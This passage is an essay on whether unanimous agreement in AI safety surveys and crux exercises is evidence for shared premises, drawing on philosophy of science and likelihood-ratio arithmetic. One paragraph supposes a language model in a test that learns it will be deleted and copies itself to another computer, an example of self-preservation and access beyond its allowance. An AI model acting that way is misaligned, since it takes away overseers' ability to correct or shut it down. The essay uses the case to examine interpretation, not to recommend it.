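It is hard to check how common the earlier expectation was. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, but it ran in 2012 and 2013, before AlphaGo. The options included artificial neural networks, large datasets and methods "currently completely unknown", and nearly half of respondents chose cognitive science, the most popular option. The task questions that ESPAI introduced in 2016 were about when AI would be able to do something, not what kind of system would do it.

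The choice of tasks still reflects the kind of AI that people were excited about in each period. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 in later rounds. Of the 32 tasks that the 2022 and 2023 surveys shared, eight are about games, including Go, poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and old Atari games. The Go item compares the number of games AlphaGo had played with the number Lee Sedol had. None of the seven tasks added in 2023 is a game. Five are programming or machine learning research, such as building a website that can take payments, and all seven specify that the system gets no further input from humans.

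The earlier expectation was also not obviously wrong. Filan noted that both AlphaGo and modern language models start by learning from human examples and then improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The most capable general systems of late 2026 are still built around language models, which counts against Filan's guess so far, but reinforcement learning plays a large part in training them. Someone who had expected general AI to "look like AlphaGo" could claim to have been half right. The expectation would be easier to judge if a survey of the time had asked about particular features, such as whether the system would learn mainly from text.

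Alex Turner gave a second example in the same interviews. In many older stories of AI takeover, the system always misinterprets what people ask for, like a literal-minded genie. Turner pointed out that language models usually do what the user means, even when the request is only a few words long, and argued that many assumptions behind the takeover story no longer hold.

Yet ESPAI still includes Russell's warning that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important than respondents did in 2016. They may have thought that a system could understand a request and still not act on it, or they may have worried about other parts of the argument. Because the passage combines several claims, the higher ratings do not show whether Turner's observation changed anyone's mind about the genie.

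Events are the most convincing way to expose a premise, but they come too late to help with some of the premises that matter most. A wrong guess about whether people could switch off general AI might do far more harm than a wrong guess about what it will look like, which wastes some of researchers' time. It therefore helps to write expectations down while they still seem obvious. The 17 interviews did this for Filan's worry about language models. Seven participants thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model and four thought it would be quite different, so there will be a record of who expected what if it does turn out differently.

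## What it is worth that nobody disputes a premise

Most premises are never exposed by an event like AlphaGo. People who read a survey or a report on a crux exercise often know only that no participant disputed a premise, and they have to decide how much that should reassure them.

### An argument about testing

The worry about undisputed premises, written out as an argument, has three lines:

1. Criticism within a group tests only the premises that some member doubts.
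2. Surveys and crux exercises record the results of that criticism.
3. So when a survey or crux exercise finds no dispute about a premise, that does not show that the premise has survived testing.

The first line is slightly too strong, because people sometimes test what they firmly believe. Engineers drive loaded lorries onto a new bridge they expect to hold, and physicists still check whether different materials fall at the same rate, though hardly any expect a difference. But such tests take time and money, which researchers will rarely spend on a claim that all their colleagues accept. The second line also needs qualifying, since participants in a crux exercise may argue for weeks and come up with new objections. But they direct these at each other's views, so they rarely challenge a view that both sides hold.

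Two different histories can lead to the same survey result. Around 1900 some eminent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, doubted that atoms existed, but experiments over the next decade convinced nearly all of them. A survey of chemists in 1920 would presumably have found no dispute about atoms, because the dispute was over. It would also have found no dispute about a premise that nobody had ever thought to doubt. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to know what people argued about earlier, which a single survey does not record.

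We need a reason besides the lack of dispute to suspect a premise, such as signs that everyone in the group picked it up from the same place. Lack of dispute alone does not make a premise more likely to be false. If it were grounds for suspicion, we would have to suspect the premise that computers exist.

### Critics who do not share the premise

Some philosophers of science think that a group needs outside help to examine what all its members believe. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Helen Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. The data may be a correlation, for example, while the hypothesis says that one thing causes another. Longino argues that background assumptions have to connect the two. Longino had used this idea in the 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge* to show how scientists can take the same data as support for rival theories, as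 Wray explains in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (1999).

Suppose a language model in a test learns that its developers plan to delete it, and then copies itself to another computer. Someone who assumes that behaviour in tests reveals a system's goals will see evidence that the model wants to survive, while someone who assumes that language models mostly continue familiar stories will see evidence about the science fiction in the training text. If everyone in a laboratory makes the first assumption, they will take "the model tried to survive" as a plain description of what happened.

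In one of Longino's examples, some economic models treat a household as if its head made all the decisions and had the same interests as the spouse, the children and any elderly parents. Economists who all start from this assumption can argue at length about what households will buy without asking who in the household decides.

Longino thinks criticism can keep such assumptions in check if a community meets four conditions. It needs public places for criticism, such as journals. Its beliefs must change over time in response to the criticism. Its members need some shared standards for judging arguments. They must also treat one another as intellectual equals, meaning nobody's view loses merely because they lack power, though not everyone needs the same authority on every subject. Longino says criticism cannot remove background assumptions altogether, but in such a community no set of them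 should prevail "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility".

That last claim depends on who belongs to the community. Eigi (2015), in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, points out that discussion may block the biases of individuals but miss a bias that the whole community shares, which is why Longino also asks for a range of perspectives. Justin Biddle objected that a perfectly open-minded person could in principle examine every belief alone. Eigi replies that people learn a perspective partly by taking part in a community, because much of what its members know is not written down. If that is right, AI researchers can't fully stand in for a hospital manager by imagining what a manager would say.

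Paul Feyerabend argues in *Against Method* that nobody can examine "from the inside" the assumptions they use all the time, even in describing what they see. A critic has to bring in a different set of assumptions and look at the familiar ones from there, since "prejudices are found by contrast, not by analysis".

One of Feyerabend's examples is Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. The jiggling contradicts an older version of the second law of thermodynamics, which did not mention molecules. But physicists could not have shown this by testing the law directly, because that would have required measuring a particle's path and the heat flowing around it more precisely than anyone can. They needed a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. Einstein used it to predict statistical properties of the jiggling, and experimenters including Jean Perrin tested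 his predictions. Without the rival theory, Feyerabend guesses, physicists would have treated Brownian motion as a curiosity.

People may dismiss some odd results in the AI surveys because of a premise nobody disputes. The forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs are almost seventy years apart. Anyone who assumes that a job is a bundle of tasks would put that gap down to wording, while someone with a different theory of what jobs are would treat it as a finding.

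Brownian motion shows that one detailed rival theory was worth having. Feyerabend makes a much broader claim, that no view can ever be left out. He even recommends that scientists keep the Book of Genesis and use it to measure the success of the theory of evolution. The Brownian motion example doesn't support this broader claim, and Feyerabend warns readers that the arguments in his own book don't express any "deep convictions".

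### The use of fixed points

Thomas Kuhn made the best-known case for shared commitments in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn observed that before Newton, every writer on optics had to start again from the foundations, because no two schools agreed on them. Once the members of a field accept the same basic theory, they can stop defending it and study particular problems in a depth they could not otherwise reach. Kuhn called this normal science and thought most good research was of this kind.

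In one of Kuhn's examples, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns. The discrepancy lasted about sixty years, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. Most physicists did not take them seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the theory was fine and the mathematics had been wrong. If physicists had given up the law when the discrepancy first appeared, they would have lost a good theory.

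Kuhn thought that shared commitments help people notice where those commitments fail, because only people who know exactly what to expect can tell that something has gone wrong. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers could tell only because they had used the theory to make such exact predictions. They kept the theory at first, and some looked for an unseen planet that would explain the difference. But the theory was at fault, and Einstein replaced it in 1915.

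So Kuhn's view does not show that shared premises are safe. Stephanie Solomon argues in a dissertation that readers have overlooked one of Kuhn's main insights, that professional hierarchies and shared assumptions limit where criticism arises and what it is about. Kuhn and Longino can both be right if most researchers in a field rely on a premise while a few people, perhaps in other fields, keep questioning it.

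AI safety may also be less able than physics to correct itself in the way Kuhn describes, because anomalies can undermine a shared premise only if it makes fairly definite predictions. Newton's theory made predictions to a fraction of a degree. The premise that capable AI systems will seek power doesn't specify how capable or how soon, so someone who holds it can explain away many years without any power-seeking.

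In the notes published as *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein defended unquestioned beliefs by arguing that we can doubt or test a claim only if we take others for granted. A historian who checks a story about Napoleon does not check whether every report of Napoleon is a forgery, because then there would be nothing left to check the story against. Wittgenstein compared the beliefs we hold fixed to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." On this view, it is a mistake to criticise a group for never having tested such a belief, because its members need the belief in order to test anything.

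This argument is persuasive for some premises behind an AI survey, such as that the respondents exist and mostly understand English. It isn't persuasive for "there will be a takeoff", because plenty of people doubt a takeoff, still reason well, and can describe what would settle the matter. Wittgenstein's own examples also show that people can later give up a premise they once treated as certain. Before his death in 1951, he wrote that we all believe it isn't possible to get to the moon, and that anyone who believed otherwise would be wrong. Astronauts first walked on the moon in 1969, the year his notes were published.

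### Which outsiders a field has to answer

A field that answered every critic would have little time for other work. Longino argues that a community has to respond to criticism from anyone if it affects whether the community reaches its own goals, but can ignore other criticism.

Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, objects that this conflicts with Longino's other claim that a community's goals should be open to criticism. Someone who attacks the goals is not helping the community reach them, so by Longino's rule the community could always decline to reply. Lari's example is a group of feminist economists who want economics to study how societies provide for people's needs, including through unpaid care, and to use interviews and fieldwork as well as models. Julie Nelson made part of this case in 1995 in a leading economics journal, yet Lari found hardly any references to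 the article in mainstream journals. The economist Diane Coyle expresses the mainstream attitude, which is close to Kuhn's, when she says that the restrictions in a subject's methods "represent its strengths and distinctive insights".

Lari's solution is to separate arguments about means from arguments about ends. Longino's rule applies when critics say that a method or assumption will not achieve a field's goals. When critics object to the goals themselves, they have to appeal to what people in general expect from science, such as useful knowledge or a fairer society. If they do, researchers in the field owe them a reply, which may be that the critics are mistaken or that sociologists are better placed to do the work. Critics who have been answered adequately should not keep repeating themselves, and a handful of researchers should not have to answer every critic.

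In AI safety, this means the field has to answer someone who denies that AI systems will have lasting interests of their own. If that critic is right, many of the field's estimates are wrong by its own standards. The two people who declined the AI Impacts survey over its neglect of "systemic problems" disagreed instead about what researchers should study. Lari thinks such people also deserve an answer, but it will be about priorities, and no estimate of extinction risk has to change if they are right. Surveys of AI risk record both kinds of criticism poorly, but missing the first kind is worse for anyone who wants to use the estimates.

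### When twenty people agree

How much agreement proves depends on how people came to agree, and a likelihood ratio makes this precise. It compares how probable the agreement would be if the premise were true with how probable it would be if the premise were false:

likelihood ratio = P(all agree, if true) / P(all agree, if false)

The odds one should assign to the premise after learning about the agreement equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

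Suppose twenty people all accept a premise, and people who judge such premises for themselves are right 70% of the time, whether the premise is true or false. If the twenty judged independently, their agreement is (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million, times as likely when the premise is true as when it is false. If they all took the belief from one book whose author is right 70% of the time, they count as one judge, and their agreement is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely. If nobody could join the group without accepting the premise, all twenty would have accepted it whether or not it was true, so their agreement is no evidence for it.

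| How the twenty came to agree | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the premise, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | About 23 million | Over 99.9999% |
| Five independent authors each persuaded four of them | 69 | 88% |
| One author persuaded all of them | 2.33 | 21% |
| Accepting the premise was a condition of entry | 1 | 10% |

A survey would give the same result in every row, 20 out of 20. A larger sample would not help a reader choose between the rows, because a thousand people who had all read the same book would still give a ratio of 2.33.

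Real groups seldom make accepting a premise a strict condition of entry, but even a weaker filter makes unanimity much weaker evidence. If everyone who accepts the premise joins but only one doubter in ten does, twenty unanimous members give a ratio of about 29. A hundred give about 19 million, which is still less than twenty would give without the filter.

If twenty people judged independently and were each right 70% of the time, they would all accept a true premise less than 0.1% of the time. So when a group is unanimous, either the question was much easier than that or the members did not judge independently. If each were right 99% of the time, all twenty would accept a true premise about 82% of the time, so the ease of the question probably explains why everyone agrees that computers exist.

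Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. Researchers can also agree because they share a bias or, as Miller notes, because they are fighting a common foe. Miller gives three conditions for knowledge to be the best explanation. The researchers should share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms ("social calibration"). Different kinds of evidence should appear to support the same conclusion. The people who agree should also be socially diverse, so that a common background or interest is unlikely to explain their agreement.

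Miller's conditions combine the common standards and the diversity that Kuhn and Longino wanted. People who lack common standards may only seem to agree, and a group that lacks diversity may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. The conditions still don't yield a number like 2.33, but a reader can check whether they hold for a particular premise, which a bare report that all the respondents said yes doesn't allow.

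### Selection and common sources in AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people attending, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related areas. Of those who replied, 59 let the organisers publish their answers. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Nobody gave less than 5%, whereas in the 2023 AI Impacts survey at least half of the researchers who answered the general question about AI gave 5% or less. The difference is large, although the questions are not quite the same, since the summit's included causes other than AI and had a deadline.

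The 59 also agreed that AGI was coming fairly soon. The organisers defined it as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. The latest year anyone gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2045, two years before the average forecast for HLMI in the 2023 survey. AI had improved a great deal since that survey, which may explain much of the difference.

Critics objected to how the organisers had chosen the participants. One said the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled them. This critic guessed that the participants represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another pointed out that someone who expects AGI to be very far away has less reason to work on AI safety, so they are less likely to become a leader in it. The organisers had warned that their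 sample was self-selected.

The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that after the first few days they had ranked the memos by the attendees' votes. This is a fair answer to the charge that the memos swayed the results, but not to the complaint about selection, because the organisers had invited the people who voted.

A comment on the forum post *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* made a similar complaint about the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. It said that nearly all the participants seemed to work for AI laboratories, for the funder Open Philanthropy, or for its close allies and grantees. A common funder makes it harder to assume that people formed their beliefs independently, but it doesn't show that those beliefs have a common source. The funder may have supported them because they had already reached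 the same view separately, or because they were good at their jobs.

There is more direct evidence of common sources. Many people enter AI safety through the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its experienced members advise newcomers to spend time in hubs such as Berkeley, Oxford and London and learn how people there think. This is probably sound career advice, but other members worry that it wastes the views of people who came to the subject on their own. One conceded that most of those views would be worse than the hubs' but thought a few would be better and might never develop if everyone went to Berkeley first.

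Field found that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. This correlation could arise because the argument is good and persuades most people who study it, or because people who already worry about AI look for arguments about it. A better test would be to teach the concept to a random half of a group of AI researchers and then compare their views with those of the other half. That would measure how persuasive the argument is, but not whether it is sound, since bad arguments can also persuade people.

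People in AI safety can reasonably reply that the same suspicion would discredit almost any field. Hardly anyone who rejects evolution becomes an evolutionary biologist, and most students learn the subject from a few textbooks. A head count of biologists who accept evolution therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Evolution is still just as certain, because the evidence for it comes from fossils, genes and experiments, which anyone can examine. A ratio of 1 means that the head count is evidence neither for nor against a premise, so a reader has to look at the underlying evidence.

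The evidence for undisputed premises varies widely. AI safety researchers now agree that AI systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they agree because such systems do it every day. Programmers who have never heard of instrumental convergence will confirm it. This premise does well on all three of Miller's conditions.

The premise that "highly capable AI systems will have lasting interests of their own" does much worse. People use "goal" in at least four ways, so two researchers who both accept the premise may not believe the same thing. Some of the evidence is theoretical, and some comes from tests of current models, but people dispute what those tests show. As for diversity, doubters are common among AI researchers in general but probably rare among those who chose to work on AI safety. If every AI safety researcher in a survey accepted the premise, that would add little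 to the arguments they could already give for it.

The lack of dispute over a premise is weak evidence that it is true. How weak depends on how many doubters stayed out of the field or left it, which a survey of the field's members cannot measure. Researchers could instead survey people who finished an AI safety fellowship and then took other jobs, and ask whether they had come to doubt any of the field's premises. If most had left for ordinary reasons such as pay or location, the field would be filtering out doubters less than critics suppose, and the agreement of those who stayed would count for more.
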